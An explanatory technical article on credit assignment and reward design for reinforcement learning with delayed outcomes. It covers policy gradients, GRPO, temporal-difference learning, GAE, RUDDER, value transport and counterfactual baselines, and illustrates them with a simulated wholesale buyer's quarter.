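# Credit assignment and reward design for reinforcement learning on delayed-outcome decisions

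## Why late results are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make well-scored actions more likely. Nobody has to show the program the right action. Engineers have used the method for board games, for steering stratospheric balloons and, in recent years, for training language models to solve mathematics problems and operate software. Learning is easiest when the score comes soon after the action. In business, policy and forecasting, the result often arrives weeks or years later, after many other things have affected it. Researchers have two broad responses. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each decision contributed to the result. *Reward design* means choosing what to score, which can include an earlier measurement that stands in for the late result.

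### A wholesale buyer's quarter

In week 1, a buyer for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler orders too little, and several restaurants receive less than they asked for. In week 4, those restaurants cut their orders. In week 6, a frost pushes up prices across the region. In week 13, the owner finds that the quarter's profit was 3,000 dollars instead of the usual 5,000.

The case simplifies SMB Bench, a test from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) in which a language model does 90 days of buying for a simulated wholesaler. The wholesaler serves walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering accounts. In some of the simulated quarters, it loses two thirds of those accounts' volume if deliveries fall 10 percent short for three weeks. In others, the cheapest supplier also starts to deliver late and cancel orders from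 Day 21. The simulator grades profit once, after the last day.

The buyer's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. Usually the rule gives probabilities, say 80 percent for a full order and 20 percent for a short one when the warehouse looks as it did in week 1. One complete recorded quarter is a *rollout*. The *return* of a decision is the total reward that follows it:

```
R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …
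```

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is 1 or a little less. With a daily γ of 0.99, a profit booked on day 90 adds about 41 percent of its amount to the return from day 1. Without discounting, every decision in the buyer's quarter has the same return, because the only reward is the final profit.

A *value function*, or critic, is a learned prediction of the return from a situation. The learner can fit it to finished rollouts or, in temporal-difference learning, to the value function's own later predictions. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Suppose a full order in week 1 leads to an average profit of 5,100 and a short order to 4,600. The 80/20 policy therefore averages 5,000, so the full order's advantage is +100 and the short order's is −400.

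The learner has only one profit figure, 3,000, rather than those averages. It can compare this figure with a *baseline*, the return it expected. With a baseline of 5,000, the difference is −2,000. On average, the short order accounts for only 400 of that, and the frost, the quarter's other decisions and chance account for the rest. The learner cannot tell from the −2,000 alone how much each contributed. The share of a result that a method attributes to one decision is that decision's *credit*.

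### The policy gradient

The basic way to learn from such a figure comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who called his family of methods REINFORCE. Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside the policy and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. After a rollout of T decisions with final reward R, the learner changes θ by

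```
Δθ = α · (R − b) · Σ_(t=1…T) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)
```

Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) makes the action at step t more likely. The step size α is a small constant, and b is the baseline. The update pushes the probability of every action in the rollout up when R − b is positive and down when it is negative.

So the bad quarter counts as much against a well-judged change of supplier in week 9 as against the short order in week 1. If a rival had closed in week 6 and its customers had come over, the quarter might have ended at 8,000, and the same update would have made short orders more likely.

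This works on average. The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the world's probabilities for what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore the average, over rollouts, of R times the sum in the update, and the learner can estimate it without a model of frosts or restaurants. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction in which expected reward increases. Over enough quarters, short orders turn up somewhat more often in bad rollouts than in good ones, well-judged supplier changes turn up somewhat more often in good ones, and the undeserved pushes cancel out.

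Subtracting the baseline does not change this average as long as b does not depend on the action taken, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to zero. It can reduce the noise a lot. With b = 0, even the bad quarter would reinforce every action taken in it, though less than a better quarter would. Williams's proof gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another, but he reported a general belief that comparing each reward with an estimate based on past rewards works better than using no baseline.

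### Four difficulties

In 1961, Marvin Minsky asked how a learning program should divide credit for a win or loss at chess among the vast number of internal decisions that went into the game. He observed that with a million decisions, giving each one a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are nearly independent. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers still paraphrase his question and broadly agree on the informal idea of credit, but have no settled mathematical definition of it.

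The wholesale case contains Minsky's difficulty and three more, and they need different remedies.

Many decisions precede the result. In SMB Bench, the buyer can make up to 60 tool calls each morning, or 5,400 in a quarter. Each call that affects profit adds noise to estimates of the other calls' effects.

The calendar time before a result arrives is a separate problem from the number of decisions that lead to it. A program can play a long game of chess against itself in seconds, while a forecast of next year's inflation involves one decision and a year's wait. A simulator removes the wait but doesn't change the number of decisions. A real wholesaler gets four quarterly results a year, and by the time one arrives, the market that produced it may have changed.

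The result also has causes other than the decision. The frost is an *exogenous factor*, meaning it affects profit but does not depend on the buyer's order. Suppose such factors, together with everything else that varies, give quarterly profit a standard deviation of 3,000, and the true difference in profit between a full and a short order in week 1 is 500. For that difference to reach twice its standard error, the learner needs about 288 quarters with each order, or 144 years of trading in total. A learner can also wrongly blame outside causes for a bad result. In one SMB Bench run that Bansal and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand on Day 33, and it was Day 71 before it switched on the emergency purchases that protect customers from short deliveries. Learning from old records adds the problem of confounding, where one factor affects both the decision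 and the result.

Some facts never reach the learner. When a shelf is empty, the sales log shows what the shop sold but not what shoppers would have bought, so part of the cost of understocking is missing from the data. More data of the same kind does not help. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a short proof that a hidden fact can make it impossible to determine even whether an action's effect is positive or negative. Here is the proof in the buyer's terms.

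Suppose a festival is coming on half of all days. A buyer hears of it by telephone, orders extra stock on exactly those days, and always meets the profit target. The written record contains the orders and the results but not the calls. In one possible case, a normal order would have missed the target on festival days, and extra stock would have done no harm on ordinary days, so ordering extra raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points on average. In another, a normal order would have been enough on festival days, but extra stock would have spoiled on ordinary days and caused the buyer to miss the target, so ordering extra lowers the chance by 50 percentage points on average. Both cases produce the same record, so no method that uses only the record can determine whether ordering extra helps or hurts on average.

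### How little one result tells

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a learner can extract from a single result. If the result is binary, such as profit above or below a target, and success has probability p, then on average it carries

```
H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)  bits
```

A result that reports only success or failure provides at most 1 bit of information, when the two are equally likely. At a success probability of 1 percent, the average falls to about 0.08 bits. A success then provides 6.6 bits, but 99 results in 100 are failures, which provide about 0.015 bits each. The learner therefore needs at least a dozen rollouts to collect one bit. If each of the buyer's 5,400 possible tool calls were a choice between two equally plausible options, a list of the correct ones would take 5,400 bits.

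A profit figure in dollars can carry more than 1 bit of information, but some of that information is about the frost rather than the decisions. The 1-bit limit also applies only to the result. The rollout also contains delivery notes, order histories and prices, but the REINFORCE update doesn't use them to divide credit among the decisions, because it weights every decision by the same number.

### Language models as policies

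A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token at each step. Zhang distinguishes two ways to define the model's actions and situations. When the model answers a mathematics problem in a single response, the action is the next token, and the situation is the question plus everything written so far, all of which the model can see. When it works as an agent, using tools over a long task, the action is a *turn*, which is one complete response or tool call followed by the environment's reply. The situation then includes things outside the text, such as what is actually in the warehouse.

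The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the policy-gradient update is the same whether each token or each turn is treated as an action. The choice changes where a method can assign different amounts of credit. According to Zhang, a single answer runs from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and an agent's rollout often runs from 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 turns or more.

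A critic for such a policy is usually a second model of similar size, which makes it expensive. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did without one. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the policy several times on the same task and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. In its simplest form, for a group of G rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is

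```
A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_G) / G
```

and every token in the rollout receives that same number. If four runs of the buyer's quarter end with profits of 8,000, 6,000, 5,000 and 1,000, the average is 5,000 and the advantages are +3,000, +1,000, 0 and −4,000. The average includes the rollout's own reward, which seems to break the rule that the baseline must not depend on the action. The damage is slight: as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows, leaving the rollout's own reward out of the average only multiplies every advantage by G/(G − 1), here 4/3.

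Some versions, the original among them, also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group of four gives these advantages:

| Successes in four | Success / failure, average subtracted | Success / failure, also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no successes / 0 | undefined |
| 1 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
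| 2 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 / no failures | undefined |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the division by standard deviation because it gives extra weight to tasks that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), overstates this effect when it uses a group that splits 7 to 1 as an example and describes evenly split groups as almost drowned out. In a 7–1 group, division raises the size of the odd rollout's advantage to 2.65, compared with 1 for each rollout in an even group of eight. This increases the 7–1 group's relative weight, but the even group still has more in total. With division, the sizes of the advantages sum to 5.3 for the 7–1 group and 8 for the even one, compared with 1.75 and 4 without it.

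GRPO solves part of the buyer's problem, because comparing four runs with the same frost largely removes the frost's effect. But it requires running the same quarter four times, which is possible in a simulator but not for a real wholesaler. It also gets no learning signal when all four runs succeed or all four fail.

Bansal and colleagues ran into that limit when they trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a closely related method. They restored the simulator to a morning late in an earlier run, let the model finish the quarter four times, and gave a reward of 1 to each attempt that ended with more profit than the earlier run. Of 16 such groups, 8 were all successes or all failures and contributed nothing to training. In one of the mixed groups, two attempts beat the earlier run by $907 and $748 and received advantages of +1, while two fell short by $94 and $105 and received −1. One of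 the losing attempts had withdrawn its protection of customers and the other had run out of cash, but every token the model wrote in either attempt over those 30 simulated days received the same −1, including the tokens for sensible purchases. Zhang describes the same problem in agents generally. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct later actions receive an equal share of the penalty. Process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution, are one attempt to separate the good steps from the bad.

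## Carrying a late reward back to earlier decisions

A value function gives the learner a prediction at every step, not just one number per rollout. If the predicted profit falls between Monday and Tuesday, something that happened on Monday probably lowered it. But the learner first has to learn to predict accurately, and in the buyer's quarter the only reward comes at the end.

### Waiting for the result or learning from the next prediction

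A *Monte Carlo* learner waits until the rollout ends and then moves every prediction toward the return that actually followed. A *temporal-difference* (TD) learner moves each prediction toward the next one, plus any reward in between. With V(s) for the predicted return from situation s, the two updates are:

```
Monte Carlo:          V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α · (R_t − V(s_t))
Temporal-difference:  V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α · (r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t))
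```

The bracketed term in the second line is the *TD error*, written δ_t. It is positive when a step turns out better than the learner predicted.

As an example, a chain of four weeks has a reward of 1 at the end of week 4. There is no discounting, so the correct prediction for every week is 1. All predictions start at 0, and the step size α is 0.5.

| Runs completed | TD, week 1 | TD, week 2 | TD, week 3 | TD, week 4 | Monte Carlo, every week |
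|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

In the first run, only week 4 has a reward to learn from. In the second, week 3's prediction moves halfway toward week 4's, which is now 0.5. Each run extends the reward's effect back by one week. In a chain of 90 days, the first day's prediction would stay at exactly 0 for 89 quarters and reach half its correct value after 179, which is nearly 45 years of trading. Monte Carlo would bring it to half its correct value in one quarter.

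The step size α affects how quickly the number of TD updates needed grows with the delay. With a fixed α, the number of runs needed in this chain grows only in proportion to its length. If α is instead 1/n at the n-th visit, so that each prediction is the plain average of its past targets, every extra step multiplies the number of runs by about 2.7, and a ten-step chain needs roughly 9,000 runs to get the first prediction halfway. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that the number of updates grows exponentially with the delay, which is true of the second case but not the first.

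TD learning is useful despite this handicap because Monte Carlo targets are noisy. The Monte Carlo target for week 1 includes the effect of that quarter's frost, while the TD target is the prediction for week 2, which averages over the frosts of all earlier quarters. But this introduces bias, because any error in the prediction for week 2 carries over to week 1. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, regard bias as a worse problem than noise. More data reduces noise, but a biased learner can settle on a policy that a small change would improve, however much data it has. Learning from predictions also helps when episodes are so long that waiting for complete returns takes too much computation and memory, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out.

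### Eligibility traces and generalized advantage estimation

An *eligibility trace* lets one TD error change many earlier predictions. Each situation has a trace, which rises by 1 when the learner visits that situation and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every later step. At each TD error δ, the learner changes every prediction by α times δ times the trace of its situation. The setting λ ranges from 0, which gives the one-step TD learning of the table, to 1, which amounts to Monte Carlo learning. With λ at 0.9, the first run of the four-week chain would leave the predictions at 0.36, 0.41, 0.45 and 0.5. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used this kind of learning to reach the level of human experts at backgammon.

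A trace records how recently something happened, which is a poor guide to whether it affected the result. Pignatelli and colleagues warn that methods relying on recency reinforce the actions closest to the result, even when a much earlier action was responsible. At λ = 0.9, the trace of the buyer's first day has shrunk to less than 0.01% of its initial value by day 90.

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, applies the same weighting to advantages. It adds up the TD errors from the decision onward, with less weight on later ones:

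```
δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)
A_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …
```

At λ = 0, the advantage is the single TD error δ_t. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is the actual return minus V(s_t), as in REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

The buyer's bad quarter shows what happens in between. The critic predicted a profit of 5,000 and the quarter ended at 3,000. Suppose the short order in week 1 cost 400 and the frost in week 6 cost the other 1,600, with no discounting. One critic has seen enough quarters for its prediction to drop by 400 as soon as the short order goes out. Another critic's prediction drops only in week 4, when the restaurants cut their orders. Both drop by 1,600 at the frost. GAE then gives the week 1 order these advantages:

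| λ | Critic whose prediction drops in week 1 | Critic whose prediction drops in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −450 | −100 |
| 0.95 | −1,638 | −1,581 |
| 1 | −2,000 | −2,000 |

With the better critic, λ = 0 assigns exactly the right credit. With the slower critic, λ = 0 assigns no blame to the short order in any quarter and assigns it instead to whatever the buyer did in week 4. With λ = 1, the critic's slowness does no harm, but the short order is blamed for the full effect of the frost. That error averages out over many quarters, as it does with plain REINFORCE.

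The right λ depends on how good the critic is. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, with γ between 0.99 and 0.995. At λ = 0, the bias was excessive and performance was poor. These values do not transfer easily to slow decisions, because the robot acted every hundredth of a second and a γ of 0.995 therefore covers about two seconds.

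### What discounting removes

A discount factor γ covers roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, the distance at which a reward has lost almost two thirds of its weight. That is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004 percent of its weight at γ = 0.99 and about 37 percent at γ = 0.999.

The definition of a step therefore matters as much as γ. If the buyer's step is a day, then with a γ of 0.999 the final profit keeps over 90 percent of its weight when discounted back to day 1. If the step is a tool call and the buyer makes all 5,400 of them, the final profit keeps about 0.5 percent.

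Schulman and colleagues want to maximise the undiscounted total reward. They use the discount factor γ only to reduce the noise in distant rewards, which depend on many things besides the action, and not because earlier rewards are worth more, as in economics. This is harmless when an action's effect fades within about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The short order doesn't meet that condition, because its effect reaches the reward only on the last day.

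A better critic corrects the bias from λ, which comes entirely from errors in its predictions, but it cannot correct the bias from γ. The critic learns to predict discounted profit, so even a perfect one gives the short order too little blame.

Setting γ to 1 restores the distant reward to full weight, but also gives full weight to every reward in between. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the effect on learning when an early action affects only a late reward and the agent collects unrelated rewards in the meantime. It uses the policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's variance. Once the unrelated rewards vary a lot, this ratio falls in inverse proportion to their variance, so ten times the reward variance takes about ten times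 as many rollouts to offset.

### RUDDER: turning changes in the prediction into rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoid the slowness of TD learning by changing the rewards. Their method, RUDDER, trains a model on finished rollouts to predict, after each step, the final return. Each change in the prediction becomes the reward for the step that produced it.

Suppose the reward is 1 if the buyer's quarter meets its profit target and 0 otherwise, and that after five successive decisions the model predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. RUDDER gives the first decision the first prediction, 0.2, and gives each later decision the change from the previous prediction, so the other four receive 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.2. The five rewards add up to the original 1. If the last prediction had been 0.9, a correction of 0.1 at the end would have made up the difference.

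With no discounting and a single reward at the end, these changes have the same form as the TD errors that GAE uses at λ = 0. But RUDDER's model learns its predictions from the final return of each complete rollout, as in Monte Carlo learning, so information about the result does not have to pass through 90 intermediate predictions. The model is also a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same until the network stores something new, and errors common to two consecutive predictions cancel when RUDDER subtracts one from the other. A network that evaluated each situation separately would make small unrelated errors, and each would become a false reward.

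A model that predicts returns from whole sequences can end up assigning all the credit to the end. The quarter's profit can be read from the cash balance on the last day, so the model could predict it without using week 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues counter this by giving the network the differences between consecutive situations, which do not contain the running total.

The paper proves that redistributing the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because every rollout keeps its original total. The final correction ensures this even if the predictions are bad. The paper also proves that when the predictions are exact, so that each step's expected reward equals the difference between consecutive true values, the expected future reward is zero at every point. The learner can then compare actions by averaging only the rewards that immediately follow them. This redistribution is specific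 to one policy, so the model has to keep relearning it as the policy improves. The paper acknowledges that convergence to a best policy is hard to prove.

The experiments support RUDDER most clearly on small problems built to have delays. In one, an agent on a 15 × 15 grid loses 50 points at the second step if it makes the right two opening moves, then gains 150 at step 20. Any other opening earns 50 at once and nothing later. Arjona-Medina and colleagues ran this and two other artificial tasks 100 times each at various delays and counted the episodes each method needed to reach 90 percent of the best return. On all three tasks, RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than every alternative they tried, including TD learning with traces, and its lead grew with the delay.

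RUDDER's advantage was less clear on 52 Atari games, where the RUDDER paper compared it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, run here with GAE. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO on 20. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and PPO on 23. Coin tosses would split 52 games at least as unevenly as those final scores about half the time. The paper reports considerable gains on four games selected for their delayed rewards. In one of them, Bowling, the points arrive at the end of the episode, and RUDDER moved them to the actions that steered the ball. Even there, it redistributed rewards only within stretches of 500 frames. The paper lists very long sequences and misleading false rewards among RUDDER's weaknesses, and predicts little benefit where rewards are not delayed.

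Later researchers simplified the decomposition, as *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) recounts. One group fits a reward for each step directly, so that the sum comes as close as possible to the return:

```
minimise  ( R − [ r̂(s_1, a_1) + r̂(s_2, a_2) + … + r̂(s_T, a_T) ] )²
```

Another method spreads the return evenly, which would give each of the buyer's five decisions 0.2. A compromise is to fit the return from a random subset of the steps, which takes less computation on long rollouts but gives less accurate estimates.

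### Linking two distant moments directly

RUDDER still produces a prediction at every step between the decision and the result. Two methods from DeepMind jump over the interval.

*Temporal value transport*, from Hung and colleagues, uses an agent that stores a memory of each moment and can search those memories later. One of its tests is Key-to-Door. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, which earns nothing. It then spends a long stretch collecting apples for points, and at the end it can open a door for a further reward if it has the key. A discounting learner has almost no reason to pick up the key. But an agent standing at the door can predict its reward better if it looks up whether it took the key. When such a lookup is strong enough, the method adds the value predicted at that moment (t₃) to the learning target for the remembered moment (t₁):

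```
target for t₁ = r_(t₁) + γ·V(s_(t₁+1)) + η·V(s_(t₃))
```

The factor η reduces the value slightly each time, and was 0.9 in one experiment. The method skips memories within about 1/(1 − γ) steps of the lookup, because ordinary TD learning handles those. Learning starts when the agent occasionally picks up the key at random and the later lookup connects that pickup with the door.

In a harder test, the agent had to search a two-room maze for a coloured square, collect apples for 30 seconds and then choose the matching colour for 10 points. Each apple was worth five points, and the total from apples had a variance of 630. The same agent without value transport scored about 4.5 on the final choice, slightly better than guessing, because it sometimes came across the square by chance. With value transport, it learned to look for the square and solved the task, whether the apple phase lasted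 30 or 60 seconds.

Hung and colleagues also found that a plain agent with γ = 1 could learn Key-to-Door when the apple rewards varied little, but did steadily worse as they varied more. In that task, the unrelated rewards hurt learning more than the delay did. When a lookup is irrelevant, value transport credits a moment that did not contribute to the reward. On one of the ordinary tasks that Hung and colleagues tried, the agent did slightly worse with value transport than without it.

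Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, replaced the memory lookup with a regression. Their model tries to explain each reward as the sum of what the present situation contributes and what every earlier situation contributed. It learns by minimising

```
( r_t − b(s_t) − g(s_t) · [ c(s_0) + c(s_1) + … + c(s_(t−1)) ] )²
```

Here b is the contribution of the present situation, and c is the contribution of an earlier one. The gate g, between 0 and 1, controls how much earlier situations count toward the present reward. Once the model has learned c, the agent receives c(s), the *synthetic return*, as extra reward when it reaches situation s. This requires no lookup or complete rollout at that point, whereas temporal value transport needs the earlier and later situations to be in the same stretch of training data.

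To check that credit skipped the interval, Raposo and colleagues built a chain in which the agent gets a reward only if it visited a particular state earlier, and they blocked TD learning from passing anything across the final transition. Random moves reach that state in 0.8 percent of episodes. The agent with synthetic returns learned to go there, and the one without them could not. In a ball-catching game that gave the reward for all 20 balls at the end, the agent with synthetic returns reached perfect scores after 60 million steps, while the ordinary agent averaged 13 after 200 million. In the Atari game Skiing, which penalizes missed gates only at the finish, their best run reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the best run of the earlier record holder, Agent57. Results varied a lot between runs, so comparing best runs overstates how well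 the method usually performs.

The gate is based on the assumption that past situations matter at only one later moment. That suits a quarter with a single result at the end better than a business whose daily sales all depend on earlier service. The sum is also a problem because, if the buyer always orders short and switches supplier in the same quarters, many ways of dividing credit between the two decisions fit the rewards equally well. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, the method doesn't determine which gets the credit.

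### When luck moves the prediction

All of these methods give credit to whatever precedes a change in the expected result, even if the agent did not cause it. Suppose the buyer places a short order one morning, and that afternoon a rival wholesaler closes. The predicted chance of meeting the target rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and RUDDER gives the day's order a reward of 0.6, although the chance would have risen just as much after a full order. Using the morning's prediction as a baseline does not correct for the closure, because that prediction was made before the news.

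Such undeserved rewards also cancel out over many quarters, but a business with four results a year has too few to rely on that. Another weakness of synthetic returns is that c(s) depends on the situation but not the action. If customers of the closed rival turn up in week 6 and profit is high in week 13, the model learns that week 6 was valuable, whether or not the buyer did anything to make it so.

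More accurate predictions don't solve this, because an accurate model should raise its forecast when a rival closes. Zhang therefore treats learned critics, including those for language-model agents, as predictive proxies for causal credit until someone checks them against what happens when the agent acts differently or continues from the same point. Hindsight baselines instead use what the learner found out after the decision to estimate how much of the result was luck.

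## Separating the effect of a choice from luck

Pignatelli and colleagues point out that a learner usually updates its policy after the rollout has ended. Its baseline can therefore use information that arrived after the decision, such as news of the frost or the rival's closure.

### Putting luck into the baseline

Suppose a decision a is either 0 or 1, and the return is

```
return = 2a + M
```

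where M is market luck of +10 or −10. All four combinations are equally likely. Choosing 1 is always worth 2 more than choosing 0. The average return is 1, so the ordinary baseline is 1, and a baseline that includes M is 1 + M.

| Decision | M | Return | Advantage estimate, baseline 1 | Advantage estimate, baseline 1 + M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 12 | +11 | +1 |
| 1 | −10 | −8 | −9 | +1 |
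| 0 | +10 | 10 | +9 | −1 |
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −11 | −1 |

With either baseline, the estimates average +1 for choosing 1 and −1 for choosing 0, but their variance is 101 with the ordinary baseline and 1 with M included. The learner needs about 200 rollouts of each choice with the ordinary baseline before the difference of 2 reaches twice its standard error, but only one of each with M included.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proved when this is allowed. Write Φ for the later facts that go into the baseline, and V(s, Φ) for the average return given the situation and those facts. If Φ is independent of the action given the situation, then, without discounting,

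```
average of Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · (R_t − V(s_t, Φ_t))  =  gradient of the expected return

average of (R_t − V(s_t, Φ_t))²  ≤  average of (R_t − V(s_t))²
```

The first line means that the baseline adds no bias. Independence means that knowing Φ leaves the probabilities of the actions at π, so their gradients still sum to zero, as they do with an ordinary baseline. The second line means that the advantage estimate is at least as precise as before, because the best prediction from more information cannot have a larger average squared error. (The paper's appendix prints the inequality behind this step backwards, but the theorem is correct.)

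The condition only has to hold given the situation. A buyer who sees a frost warning may order more, so frosts and large orders go together in the records. This does no harm if the warning is part of the recorded situation, but the condition fails if the buyer hears of the frost by telephone and nobody records the call, as in the festival example.

Sometimes the designer already knows which facts are luck. Mesnard and colleagues describe a StarCraft II program whose baseline included what the opponent could see at that moment. The wholesaler could use a regional price index in the same way. If the index explains 90 percent of the variance in profit, the buyer needs about 29 quarters with each order size, instead of 288, to detect the effect of a short order. That is a little over 14 years in total. A poor estimate of how the index affects profit would make the baseline less precise but would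 not bias it, because any function of the situation and Φ is a valid baseline under the independence condition. That condition holds only if the buyer is too small to move regional prices.

### When the baseline contains the effect

If a baseline includes the restaurants' smaller orders in week 4, it will correctly predict a bad quarter, so the short order that caused those smaller orders will receive almost no blame. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the learner treats the outcome as chance and all actions as equivalent.

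Even a partial leak shrinks the estimated advantage. In the example above, suppose Φ contains M and a delivery note that matches the decision 90 percent of the time. The baseline is then M + 1.8 when the note shows 1 and M + 0.2 when it shows 0. The average advantage of choosing 1 falls from 1 to 0.36, and it would be 0 if the note were perfectly accurate. The variance of the estimates also falls from 1 to 0.36, so low variance is not evidence that a baseline is valid.

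A leak can also reverse the sign of the advantage. Let M be +2 or −2 instead, and let the baseline use the number 4a + M, which the decision affects more strongly than it affects the return. That number is 2 both when a choice of 1 meets bad luck and returns 0, and when a choice of 0 meets good luck and returns 2. The baseline in both cases is 1, so the better choice gets an advantage of −1 and the worse one gets +1. In the other two cases the number determines the return exactly and the advantage is 0, so on average the learner moves toward the worse choice.

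Mesnard and colleagues give a correction that removes the bias even when Φ depends on the action. It multiplies the baseline by a ratio of probabilities:

```
corrected baseline = [ π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ) ] · V(s, Φ)
```

P(a | s, Φ) is the probability that the action was a, given the state s and the later facts Φ. When the learner averages over actions, this probability cancels the one in the denominator, and the gradients of π again sum to zero. The correction works only if Φ never rules out an action the policy could have taken, so it cannot repair a baseline that uses a perfectly accurate delivery note.

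The correction can also leave the variance higher than the ordinary baseline does. With the 90 percent note, it restores the average advantages of +1 and −1, but the variance rises to about 182, compared with 101 for the ordinary baseline. When the note is wrong, which happens one time in ten, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the baseline subtracts five times M instead of M. Mesnard and colleagues therefore prefer to keep information about the action out of Φ, which makes the ratio 1.

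### Learning which facts are luck

The method, *counterfactual credit assignment*, trains several neural networks together. One takes in the whole rollout and produces Φ. Another predicts the return from the situation and Φ, and its training signal favours including facts in Φ that matter to the return. A classifier predicts the action from the situation and Φ. A penalty on the difference between its predictions and the policy's probabilities removes information about the action from Φ.

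In the first experiment, the learner saw a number between −10 and 10 and had to answer with the same number. Its reward was minus the squared error, plus random noise. It then received a list of figures that mixed the number, the answer and the noise together. As the noise grew, the ordinary policy gradient performed much worse, while counterfactual credit assignment was largely unaffected. But at very low noise, counterfactual credit assignment performed worse, because Φ still contained some information about the answer and the method attributed part of the deserved reward to chance. When Mesnard and colleagues weakened the penalty, performance fell dramatically.

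In a harder version of Key-to-Door, the task in which picking up a key earns a reward only at the end, the ten apples in an episode are worth either 1 point each or 10 points each, and opening the door is worth 1. An agent that collects every apple but never uses the key scores 10 or 100, so its ordinary baseline is the average, 55. With that baseline, the advantage estimate for opening the door with the key is +46 when apples are worth 10 points and −44 when they are worth 1, while the estimate for ignoring the key is +45 or −45. Once the baseline accounts for the value of an apple in that episode, the estimates are 1 with the key and 0 without it.

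An ordinary actor-critic learner (a policy gradient with a learned value function) needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80 percent of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment learned the task quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1 point, both methods solved the task. The network that produced Φ had learned to attend mostly to the moments just after the agent picked up an apple and very little to the door, which is the division between luck and skill that the theorem requires.

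The third experiment is more like running a business, because the agent starts new tasks before it learns how earlier ones turned out. In each task it chooses one of two coloured squares, and it finds out whether the choice was right only later, in another room. An episode lasts 140 steps and mixes up to six tasks in random order. A correct choice is worth 80 or 100 points in the two easy tasks and between 2 and 10 in the four hard ones. Counterfactual credit assignment solved all six tasks in under 500 million steps, while the actor-critic learner had not solved the hard ones after 2 billion.

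These results come from small simulated worlds with large amounts of training data. The method doesn't require a model of the environment, but it needs enough rollouts to train the classifier accurately. Mesnard and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate classifier misestimates luck and so biases learning. A wholesaler with four results a year can choose a price index by hand but has far too little data to train these networks.

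### Working backward from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how much more likely the action looks once the outcome is known. Let h(a | s, y) be the probability that the learner took action a in situation s, given that it later reached situation y. Bayes' rule gives

```
h(a | s, y) / π(a | s)  =  P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)
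```

A ratio above 1 means that the action made y more likely. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching y. The contribution of a reward r received at y to the advantage of action a is

```
( h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) − 1 ) · r
```

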